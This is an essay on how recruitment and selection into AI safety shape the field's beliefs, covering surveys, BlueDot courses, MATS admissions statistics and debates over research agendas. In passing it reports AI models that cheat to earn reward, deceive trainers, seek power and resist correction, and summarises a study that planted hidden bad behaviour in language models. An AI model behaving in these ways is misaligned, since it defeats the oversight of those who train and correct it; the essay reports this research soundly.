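If 1,000 people hear the argument, 5% accept it, and only those 50 join the field, a survey of the field will find unanimous agreement. The result will be the same whether the argument is sound and 950 people failed to see it, or it is unsound and 50 people were wrongly persuaded. Anyone who gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound before the survey should therefore still give it 50% afterwards.

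The 950 who left could tell us more. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are especially good at finding mistakes in this kind of reasoning, as judged by tests unrelated to AI.

| | Skilled people who accept (of 100) | Others who accept (of 900) | Size of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rises with skill | 20 (20%) | 30 (3.3%) | 50 |
| Skill makes no difference | 5 (5%) | 45 (5%) | 50 |
| Acceptance falls with skill | 1 (1%) | 49 (5.4%) | 50 |

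All three fields are unanimous. But in the first case, skilled people are six times as likely as others to accept the argument, which is some evidence that it is sound, although 80 of the 100 skilled people still reject it. In the last case, skilled people are less likely than others to accept the argument, which is evidence against it.

Looking only at people who work in the field can mislead. If employers in the second case hired only skilled people, the field would consist of five very able people, even though ability had nothing to do with who accepted the argument. The comparison therefore has to include people who doubt the argument. Gates and Field included them, but the links they found between sympathy and university rank, and between familiarity and concern, have other plausible explanations.

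A fair test would also have to define skill independently of what people conclude, and people disagree about which skills matter. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruism's work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and argue that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how people in the movement justify what they do. If people in the field decide who counts as an expert on AI risk, the experts will almost certainly agree with each other.

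This kind of selection makes people agree only on the claim they had to accept to enter the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people who all took the idea of AI as an existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Beyond that, they disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. A handful objected to the interview project itself, because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time theorising about how their work would help. Agreement among such people is stronger evidence when it concerns a claim they didn't have to accept to enter the field.

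### A community that produces its own knowledge

Real entrants to the field are a less tidy group than the fifty. In 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how its ideas spread. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), the resulting paper, examines forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and community-building through web forums and career advice.

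Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the people involved form an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They also conclude that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, debates on the forums, chooses a career because of those debates and joins a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student returns to the forums to read research on making the models safer.

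In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed described a shared canon that also included Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. People posted research on the forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the same picture of the field and adds that the field has its own terminology and developed mainly outside universities. Shared books and terminology make collaboration faster, but they also make people's judgments less independent, because many who agree may be repeating what they learned from the same few authors.

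Some of Ahmed's observations do not fit a model in which people accept the argument and then join. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's fund to get out of teaching for a term, and thought of it as an ordinary grant. She also kept meeting people in clothes with effective altruism logos who said they liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. Neither group had to find the argument convincing first. If they came to accept it later, money and friendship could have influenced them, but they would not have been selected for already agreeing.

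The study describes how a community maintains its beliefs but cannot test whether they are right. A community with a correct theory would also have forums, favourite books and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues chose activities that build the community or spread its ideas, so they were bound to find plenty of both. They also deliberately excluded parallel groups such as AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms like discrimination, so the study cannot show whether AI safety is unusually closed.

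*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyses co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences. Of the co-authorship ties involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author. The figure was almost as high for ethics authors, at 68.2%, although nobody needs to accept a claim about superintelligence to work on biased algorithms. A research network can therefore be closed even if people don't have to accept a difficult argument to join it.

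The headline figure, that 83.1% of ties stay within one side, probably exaggerates the divide, because the calculation seems to leave out every author whose papers mix the two vocabularies. Those authors make up 51% of the network, and the three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation excludes them.

Few replies to Ahmed and colleagues have been published. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader complained that they couldn't find the main point. The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. The issue's editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were proving hard to publish, and that the contributors had reviewed each other's work. Critics of AI safety research object to similar practices there.

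The special issue is also a partial answer to Sempere's complaint that nobody organises the opposition. One contributor, Émile Torres, had spent ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, before becoming one of its harshest critics. But even these critics felt outmatched. The co-editor Jacob Metcalf said his side lacked the other's "money and attention and coherence". The critics also wrote mostly about ideology, funding and power. Those subjects matter, but knowing who funded an argument doesn't help a reader find which of its steps is false.

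### Cautious and speculative reasoners

Perhaps the two sides differ less in ability than in what they accept as a reason. Bensinger thought many machine learning researchers confused caution in making predictions with caution in making decisions. In an example he borrowed from Yudkowsky, a cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay to cross a toll bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, mostly in heavy lorries. Researchers who predict that AI will have modest effects are cautious like the accountant, but Bensinger wanted them to be cautious like the engineer.

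A reader replied that the difference is more fundamental, because many researchers doubt that abstract argument can establish anything dramatic without direct evidence. Such a person may write "10%" when a survey asks for the chance of human extinction, but the number does not describe a belief they act on. This would help explain why so many researchers give alarming estimates and carry on as before.

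The suggestion fits the conference authors' calls for more evidence in the introductions they read, but it remains a conjecture. A test would have to measure both reasoning ability and willingness to trust abstract arguments, preferably with examples unrelated to AI, and see which better predicts whether people accept the argument.

Either habit can lead people astray. The same reader recalled that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many experts said there was no good evidence that masks worked and did not recommend them, although masks were cheap and might have helped. Sempere's land tax example shows the opposite mistake, trusting a neat argument that leaves out a practical difficulty. If habit divides the two sides, then AI safety attracts people who trust long arguments, and machine learning conferences attract people who want experiments. The conference attendees' doubts would then be no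 more independent than the agreement of people in AI safety.

Outside checks would help with both problems, but they are hard to arrange for a danger that nobody can safely test to the point of failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the field should treat every safety claim as a conjecture and have independent teams try to break it. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%.

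## 2020 to 2026: courses and fellowships

In late 2020, someone who had read *Superintelligence* and wanted to go further still had to find their own way through years of papers and blog posts. Cambridge, in England, had a discussion group, but newcomers without the background tended to drift away. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put the best readings in order. EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, tried the result on the leaders of similar groups in early 2021. It opened the course to the public that summer as AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the mental work people can.)

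Participants read for about two hours a week for seven weeks and discussed the readings online in groups of about five, guided by a more experienced person. Some said afterwards that it helped to meet people who took the subject seriously rather than treating it as science fiction. The course may therefore have both shortened the argument and made it seem less strange.

### Week by week in late 2021

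*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* sets out the third version of the syllabus, which opened with an optional week on machine learning. The next three weeks covered the arguments for worrying about AI risk.

Week 1 covered what AGI is, when it might arrive, and why methods that rely on computing power tend to beat those that rely on human design. Week 2 covered the two faults in the fourth step of the classic argument, under the names outer alignment (rewarding the right thing) and inner alignment (making sure the system learns the goal the reward was meant to teach), followed by a chapter in which Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence. Week 3 covered how such faults could lead to catastrophe, partly because a misaligned system might deceive the people training it.

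In weeks 4 to 6, participants studied remedies. They learned how to train a system on people's behaviour and feedback, and how to split a hard task into parts that people can check. They also read about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and about MIRI's mathematical research. Week 7 covered governance, and participants then did a project of their choice.

One participant in the first round had assumed from popular introductions that any AI trained on an objective must pursue that objective in the world. They learned from a course reading on goals and agency that this was a separate claim that needed its own argument. When the participant pointed out that the new syllabus no longer required any reading on the question, Ngo added part of Carlsmith's report. In this case the course made the argument longer by adding a step that the popular introductions had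 skipped.

Other participants found the readings too philosophical and asked for more about current machine learning. Later versions moved in that direction.

### How much is argument and how much is technique

BlueDot Impact, founded in August 2022, took over the course. The 2025 column below is based on a near-copy of BlueDot's alignment course made by TAISI, a Toronto group. The 2026 column is based on BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*. Times are in minutes.

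| Week or unit | Late 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AGI is (80) | Large language models | Why building AI safely is hard (110) |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment (115) | What alignment is (130) | Training safer models (205) |
| 3 | Threats and types of solution (110) | Learning from feedback | Detecting danger (160) |
| 4 | Learning from humans (at least 60) | Scalable oversight | Understanding AI (155) |
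| 5 | Splitting up tasks (120) | Robustness, unlearning and control | Minimising harm (160) |
| 6 | Interpretability and MIRI's approach (115) | Interpretability | Starting to contribute (170) |
| 7 | Governance (125) | Technical governance | |
| 8 | Project | Contributing | |

The 2021 course had 4 hours 35 minutes of reading on the case for AI risk and about 5 hours 25 minutes on techniques, so the case for risk made up 46% of the two combined. The first figure covers the first three weeks, excluding half an hour of reading that surveyed possible solutions.

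In 2026, the readings on why building AI safely is hard take 1 hour 50 minutes. The four units on technique take about 11 hours 20 minutes for someone who studies one company's safety tests, so argument makes up 14% of the total. The times for technique may include exercises, but even if exercises took half of that time, argument would make up only 24% of the reading time.

The argument also changed. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* omits Bostrom's chapter, one of the longest readings in 2021, and includes a piece on recent models that cheat to earn their reward. In 2025, its *Unit 2* assigned Steinhardt's posts, which the conference authors surveyed by Gates and Burns liked best. The 2026 unit still requires Cotra's introduction, which the same authors ranked seventh out of eight.

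BlueDot Impact moved much of the case for concern into a separate course, *AGI Strategy*. Its units on the race to build AGI, the pace of progress and the pathways to harm take between 7 hours 20 minutes and 8 hours, so someone who takes both courses spends more time on the case for concern than a participant did in 2021. The case is different, though, because participants study one of four dangers in depth, and none of them is the classic scenario of a machine that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction. The four options are concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, engineered pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

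BlueDot Impact strongly recommends that course but does not require it, so a technical person can skip it. The technical course assumes only a basic idea of how language models are trained, which a two-hour introduction covers, whereas MIRI's reading list had started with set theory. For *AGI Strategy*, BlueDot Impact tells applicants "We don't care about your CV" and addresses people who have "read some essays, watched the talks" and doubt that the companies have a serious plan. Most participants have presumably met some version of the entry argument before they apply and are already at least half convinced.

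### What became of the participants

Surveys of participants support this view. After the summer 2021 course, 83 of the 168 participants filled in a feedback form. Of these, 42% had become more concerned about AI risk and 5% less concerned, while 49% had not changed their minds. People who disliked the course were probably less likely to return the form.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact* reports 450 applications and 342 offers. Of the 342 people, 18 were working on AI safety at the start and 123 (36%) were by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.

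If BlueDot is right, about one participant in seventeen entered the field because of the course. Many of the other 85 might have entered it anyway, perhaps later. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, said in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested in the subject, so nobody can tell which of their later steps were due to the course. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, quotes this remark in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 courses and fellowships. None of the 17 had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group.

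BlueDot Impact reports that its courses grew from 400 participants in 2022 to 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, with more than 10,000 in total by 2026. It also advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such roles. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, yet BlueDot elsewhere counts only "100s" of its alumni working to make AI go well. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless far fewer people graduate than start, or many of these roles are outside the field.

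### Starting from existing research

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts by Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, argued that safety research should build on what had worked in machine learning, such as problems with clear measures of progress, while avoiding work that mainly makes AI more capable. As with DeepMind's gridworlds, a researcher who found arguments about superintelligence unconvincing could still contribute by improving a score.

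The Center's course *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* applies the same idea to teaching. According to the directory *Self study*, it covers misuse, loss of control and other risks, using concepts from existing research fields. A newcomer from one of those fields already has some of the prerequisites. A university course described in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) also concentrates on technical work, especially measurement and scale. Its premise is that AI researchers can usually improve on an objective once they can measure it, but that safety is harder to measure because it often concerns worst cases.

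Other teachers kept the classic argument but shortened it. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* takes 75 minutes, including exercises, and argues that a system could adopt instrumental goals and deliberately plan towards a misaligned end.

### Paying people before persuading them

In 2022, LessWrong users discussed a more direct solution: hiring very able people, paying them well and teaching them the subject afterwards. Critics asked why MIRI, which was not short of money, did not do this. One user worried that nobody seemed able to turn money into hours of good research, even by recruiting people of the calibre of the mathematician Terence Tao.

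Much of the dispute was about who should pay for training. A critic imagined Microsoft telling a 32-year-old engineer with ten years' experience to do a six-month unpaid internship before it would consider their application, because its software was unusual. Ordinary employers hire people first, train them afterwards and accept that some will leave. A defender of MIRI replied that companies know how to teach unusual software, but nobody yet knew how to train someone for a field without agreed methods. He added that most professions make people pay for years of education before their first job.

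The reply about training is stronger for agent foundations than for experimental work, where an engineer can begin with a well-defined task. Neither side had evidence on the most important question here, whether people who don't accept the argument can do useful safety research. They might do it as well as anyone, or they might drift towards whatever is easiest to publish because they have no view of their own about which problems are dangerous.

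Some programmes have come close to trying the idea. ML Safety Scholars, a paid summer programme that Hendrycks and Woodside helped to organise in 2022, taught machine learning and safety to undergraduates. Its form included a question about earlier exposure to AI safety, with the note "We don't expect you to have any at all!" Something similar happened by accident when professors took money from Bankman-Fried's fund as an ordinary grant. A proper trial would give the same project to equally able researchers, some persuaded by AI risk arguments and some not, and have judges compare the results without knowing which group produced them.

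### Getting into MATS

MATS also pays its fellows, but it is much harder to get into than a course. Its 2026 summer fellowship lasted 12 weeks and offered a stipend, housing, computing power and a mentor established in the field.

| Programme | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021 | About 260 | 168 | 65% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2022 | 450 | 342 | 76% |
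| MATS, summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | – | – | 4.3% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

The rate for summer 2025 rises to about 7% if only people who completed every stage are counted. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026. Between summer 2024 and winter 2026, the share of applicants with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28%, while the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. MATS now also recruits well beyond LessWrong. It sent its call for summer 2026 to a mailing list for corpus linguists.

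In 2022 the organisers described their ideal applicant as someone who knew as much about alignment research as a graduate of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, had done technical research and strongly wanted a career in alignment. By 2026 they had a more elaborate selection procedure, which MATS (2026) examined in 31 analyses.

Applicants first spent an hour or two on a general form. A language model screened the forms, then scored the remaining applicants' skills. People with high enough scores applied to individual research groups, which could ask for references, coding tests, work tests and interviews. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed the first screen and 804 reached the research groups. The groups ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers.

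For the experimental track, which three-quarters of applicants chose, MATS based 50% of the overall score on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. Mathematics made up a fifth of the technical score, and so only 7% of the total, compared with 17.5% for machine learning engineering and 10.5% for software engineering. MATS also reduced the research score of applicants whose experience was far from their chosen projects, multiplying it by 0.6 in the most distant cases. A gifted logician who could barely program would have done much better at MIRI in 2015 than in this track. MATS still has a theory track, which had 687 applicants and made 36 offers, a rate close to that of the experimental track.

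### Does an applicant have to accept the argument?

MATS has no rule requiring applicants to agree with it about AI risk, but it does look for agreement. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that MATS cares whether people want to work on AI safety "for the right reasons". Applicants put a set of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order.

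| Agreement with the reference order | Applicants | Share on a research group's list |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 438 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 440 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 449 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 15.1% |

People in the top fifth were about four times as likely as those in the bottom fifth to end up on a list. A random applicant who made a list had a higher score than a random applicant who did not about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if scores were unrelated to making a list. Most of the difference arose before the research groups saw anyone, since low scorers were less likely to reach that stage.

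This is the most direct evidence so far that a programme favours people who share the field's view of the danger. It doesn't show that disagreement itself kept people out, because applicants with more research experience may also have known more about the risks, and the table doesn't adjust for experience. Familiarity with the field also helps in the exercise, since someone who has taken a BlueDot course can probably guess which risks the field puts first, whatever they privately think. About 17 people in the bottom fifth still made a list.

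The number of AI safety courses, programmes and organisations an applicant had been involved with barely mattered. The person on the list came out ahead on that count only about 52% of the time. MATS seems to have learned more about applicants' motives from one question about priorities than from their record of attendance.

### Coding tests, references and taste

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looked at three earlier cohorts. In each, applicants who scored higher on a standard coding test were much more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to how highly mentors later rated the fellows' work (rank correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02).

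MATS concluded that it should drop the coding test or rely on it less. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only people who were admitted. Applicants with poor coding scores get in only if they are impressive in some other way. The weaker programmers in the group may therefore have other strengths that hide a real benefit of programming skill. Each correlation is also based on only 57 to 71 people.

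In all three groups, fellows with higher coding scores tended to receive lower ratings from mentors for their commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Strong programmers may care less about AI safety. The same trade-off may also explain the pattern, because if the programme admitted some people for their coding and others for their commitment, the two would be negatively correlated among fellows even if they were unrelated among applicants.

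None of the other information in the application forms predicted performance very well. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything the organisers knew beforehand accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Even those figures are probably too high, because each group had so few fellows. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor. The ratings may also be unreliable, because mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything.

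Personal connections still helped. According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, applicants with a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation were about 12 percentage points more likely to make a list. References from government, policy or other industries were associated with worse results. A referee inside the field may know more about whether someone is good at this work, but people who have never met such a referee cannot get this advantage, however well they understand the argument. Repeat applicants were also more likely to make a list (15%, compared with 6% of first-time applicants), mostly because a larger share of them passed the early stages.

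The research groups working on interpretability gave most weight to mathematics and research skill, while those working on ways to oversee and contain AI preferred software engineering and soft skills. Some groups also set a test of research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 people took it.

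### After the fellowship

MATS states that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. According to the call sent to the linguists, 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked in these fields, and a tenth had co-founded AI safety start-ups.

In a voluntary 2025 survey by MATS, alumni mentioned research or technical skills most often when explaining what had helped them (32 answers). They also mentioned a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Together, these three credentials and contacts came up more than twice as often as skills. A fellowship thus gives its graduates references that help people get through the next selection process.

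It is hard to know how many MATS fellows would have entered the field without the programme. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of alumni say they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen would probably have found another way in. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main aim is to speed talented people up. In one MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship.

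Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above the admission threshold with those just below it (regression discontinuity). If the two groups are almost equally good, any later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. MATS and similar programmes already have the scores, and anyone can look up where most applicants work now. A single fellowship has too few applicants near the threshold, so several would have to pool their data. The comparison would also help with the question of difficulty. If rejected applicants who shared the field's priorities usually entered it anyway, conviction would matter more than the training.

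### What employers lacked

By 2026 the field was no longer short of beginners. BlueDot puts the number of people working to make AI go well at "only a few thousand". In a review that Thomas-Walters cites, Weronika Żurek estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Some people complete more than one fellowship, but even half that number would be many for a field this size. Żurek instead found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, field-builders and grant-makers. In autumn 2026 MATS launched a track for founders and field-builders, which matches the shortage of field-builders that Żurek found.

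Despite such shortages, experienced people from other professions have found it frustrating to seek work in the field, according to interviews with 18 of them and with seven of the field's leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, while other posts stayed empty for months. An applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, including which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. Several people told a public health worker that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

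These applicants had often accepted the argument already, and some had left secure jobs because of it, but they had trouble showing that they belonged. Most of the interviewees had volunteered after reading an earlier article about the same problem, so they were probably more dissatisfied than the average applicant. Still, their accounts suggest that the field's vocabulary can keep people out long after they have understood and accepted the ideas behind it.

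AI systems that write code have changed the selection process less than one might expect. In summer 2026, programming and machine learning engineering still made up 28% of MATS's score for experimental work, and MATS based its case against the coding test on mentors' ratings from earlier years. BlueDot Impact has gone further. Its *Sitemap* (2026) lists a post urging participants to "vibe-code" their research projects, meaning to describe a program to an AI and let it write the code. In BlueDot's follow-up project course, people who are uncomfortable with coding can submit writing instead.

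AI has had a clearer effect on applications. MATS labelled some people's research-taste tests "Cheated" because they had misused AI tools, and applicants whose forms contained more AI-written text did slightly worse. Recruiters elsewhere describe CVs that matched the job advertisement too closely to be genuine, from candidates who could not discuss the experience they had listed. If written applications become less informative, employers will probably rely more on supervised work trials and recommendations from people they know. That would make it harder for capable people without connections to get in, even though AI makes the programming easier for them.

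## 2022 to 2026: did the route in decide what people work on?

People in AI safety have blamed recruitment for two opposite faults. Some say the long argument about superintelligence attracted people who enjoy abstraction, so the field spent too many years on theory. Others say student clubs and funded fellowships brought in people who avoid the hardest problems and run easy experiments instead. Both complaints assume that how people enter the field largely determines what they work on.

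### Seventeen experts on the movement's mistakes

The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* took place between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes, and *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* reports the answers.

| Complaint | Interviewees who raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Relied too much on theoretical arguments for AI risk | 9 |
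| Was too insular | 8 |
| Communicated badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Did research that was too theoretical | 4 |
| Thought too little for themselves | 4 |
| Underrated public support and policy | 3 |

The nine were thinking of Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Jamie Bernardi, for example, said that the early arguments anticipated an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's models get most of their ability from enormous amounts of training data. If one of today's models sought power, it might have learned to do so from people. It would not need to work out that power is useful for most goals, as the agent does in the third step of the classic argument.

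Fewer people criticised the research itself, and they were mostly talking about the past. Two mentioned MIRI's reliance on idealised agents such as AIXI.

Two of the interviewees who called the field insular said that its computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, thought many of them misunderstood human values as a result. They tended to assume that everyone can agree on some set of values, while social scientists think norms arise from how people behave towards each other. If she is right, technical training influenced both what people thought the problem was and how they tried to solve it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that people had persuaded themselves that the work they already found fun was the best way to save the world.

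These counts are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview. The interviewer chose people partly for their varied opinions and partly because they were easy to reach. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to interview. The interviews also took place after ChatGPT came out, which made it easier to see that theorists had prepared for a different kind of machine. A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* noticed that the list of mistakes seemed to come from two camps criticising each other. One wanted less theory and fewer extreme views, and the other wanted more independence from the AI companies and more work on policy.

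One interviewee, Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI before he joined the AI company Anthropic, defended the theorists. He said they had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do. A reader replied that some experiments could have started years earlier. For example, the research organisation FAR AI later found ways to attack Go programs, and the reader thought someone could have done this soon after Leela Zero came out in 2017.

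DeepMind's gridworlds, from the same year, support the reader's point. People trained in machine learning were already running safety experiments while MIRI's logicians were proving theorems, with the same technology available to both. We would expect this if background shaped research agendas. But MIRI also had a reason independent of taste, because it expected tests on weak systems to miss the failures that would matter in strong ones.

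### Searching where the light is

The theorist John Wentworth makes the opposite complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and asks how this came about. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, with the same training. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. Alice realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is much easier to see that Bob has results than to measure whether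 they make anyone safer.

Suppose 100 newcomers start on a hard problem and 100 on an easier one, and funders renew grants only for people who have results. At each renewal, 20% of those on the hard problem and 70% of those on the easier one qualify. After two renewals, 4 people are left on the hard problem and 49 on the easier one. The easier problem now has 92% of the remaining researchers, even though the two groups may have been equally able. Wentworth's account of Alice and Bob therefore does not require recruits to differ. He also concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones under this model.

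He describes a similar process at AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI meets two safety thinkers. One believes safety is incompatible with racing, but the other's views leave a little room for racing. The company adopts a simplified version of the second thinker's views as its official position, and its safety researchers then work within it.

Wentworth thinks people also turn away from hard problems on their own. His third character, Carol, notices that tampered sensors would remove the feedback she needs to check her work. She briefly wonders how to manage without it, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Later she finds a justification, perhaps that her work will help with near-term systems, which will then solve the harder problem. More often she does not think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful.

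He mainly blames effective altruism's student clubs, which he believes had become the main source of new alignment researchers. They attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who he thinks lack the technical background to see how to approach the core problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. Physicists know a great deal of applied mathematics, he explained in the discussion, so they are more likely to recognise when a new problem resembles one they can already handle. He had seen this at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He would also keep the physicists mostly separate from the existing field so that they did not pick up its habits.

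He has only an undergraduate degree, and he thinks people can gain most of the knowledge by studying alone if they stay motivated. But after trying to train newcomers, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, had already complained that the field lacked talent and commitment. He thought almost everyone in it chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, because if they tried something harder they would fail unpleasantly and lose their funding. He was less hopeful than Wentworth about recruiting proven scientists. He argued that people who excel where they can quickly check their results may not do as well where they can't, so paying celebrated researchers millions to switch fields would not produce great alignment work.

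Neither of them is mainly concerned with how hard the entry argument is. A student can follow and accept all five steps of the classic argument and still have no idea how to elicit latent knowledge. An easier entry argument would affect the research only if it also changed how many newcomers could make progress on such problems or were willing to spend years trying.

### What Wentworth's critics said

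Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that Wentworth was wrong about who the recruits were. Only about a fifth of the participants in the previous four or so MATS programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In the latest round, applicants most often found the programme through personal recommendations, posts on X, the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours, with student groups in sixth place.

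The clubs may still have been important, because someone might join one at 19 and apply to MATS five years later on a friend's recommendation. MATS participants have also passed a selective admissions process that most club members never enter. Few participants were close to Wentworth's ideal. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report that 13% of the 60 people in the summer 2023 programme had a doctorate in any subject. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports 10% for the next programme. Kidd has a doctorate in physics and disagrees with Wentworth about what newcomers need, so a physics background doesn't determine what someone will think about the field.

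Leo Gao, who works on interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, questioned whether anyone can tell in advance which research will matter. Critics of early language models said that the models only imitated understanding and that making them larger was not progress towards real intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the first paper on how such models improve with size. Gao thought that interpretability, too, might look superficial now but later lead to a general solution.

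Wentworth answered that he worried less about the amount of bad work than about the worst work in alignment also being the most popular. But he made an exception for interpretability, and agreed that it could plausibly solve the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as he expected. Interpretability is one of the main branches of empirical alignment research, so this narrows the disagreement a good deal, and it shows that part of his complaint is about how little time he expects researchers to have.

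Others doubted that people flinch. One critic said that researchers have little reason to look away from important new difficulties, because they gain respect by pointing them out. The critic also thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the central problem, and found it surprising that so many people would resist valid arguments against so many different projects. Wentworth had the impression that people often accepted his arguments but said their work was still valuable as part of a larger solution. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this, because a researcher who has flinched would give the same answer as one who honestly disagrees.

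One reader asked whether physicists make progress on the core problems, and whether anything had come of ILIAD half a year later. Wentworth's evidence was only that they saw places to start, which is far from solving a problem. Another reader thought that some researchers had the opposite fault and stuck with hopeless problems for too long. Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so many of those who refuse to give up must be working on the wrong problem.

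Two interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought people should prepare for dangerous systems that resemble today's language models, regardless of how likely such systems are, because nobody can yet study the alternatives. They compared this to dodging a truck that is heading straight for you, even though heart disease is statistically more likely to kill you.

### Researchers who changed direction

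If people's training fixed their research agenda, they should keep the same agenda when the evidence changes. Several well-known researchers did not.

Hubinger went from theory to experiments. At MIRI he was the lead author of a 2019 paper, with no experiments, on how training might produce a system with goals of its own. At Anthropic he led a study, published in 2024, that deliberately gave language models hidden bad behaviour and tested whether ordinary safety training would remove it. Both addressed much the same worry, but by the second he had models to test it on, which fits the reason he gave for MIRI's earlier reliance on theory. Leike had moved from AIXI to machine learning experiments before large language models existed, so such models can't explain every move from theory to experiments.

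Christiano went from writing logic papers to leading the alignment team at OpenAI, then returned to theory, trying to develop a mathematical way of explaining what a neural network does. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes this as trying to solve alignment through "galaxy-brained math proofs", and argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and rough intuitions. But Christiano did not return to theory because he was unable to do anything else. He had more experience than most people of running experiments at a leading laboratory, and his new organisation also tested real models for dangerous abilities.

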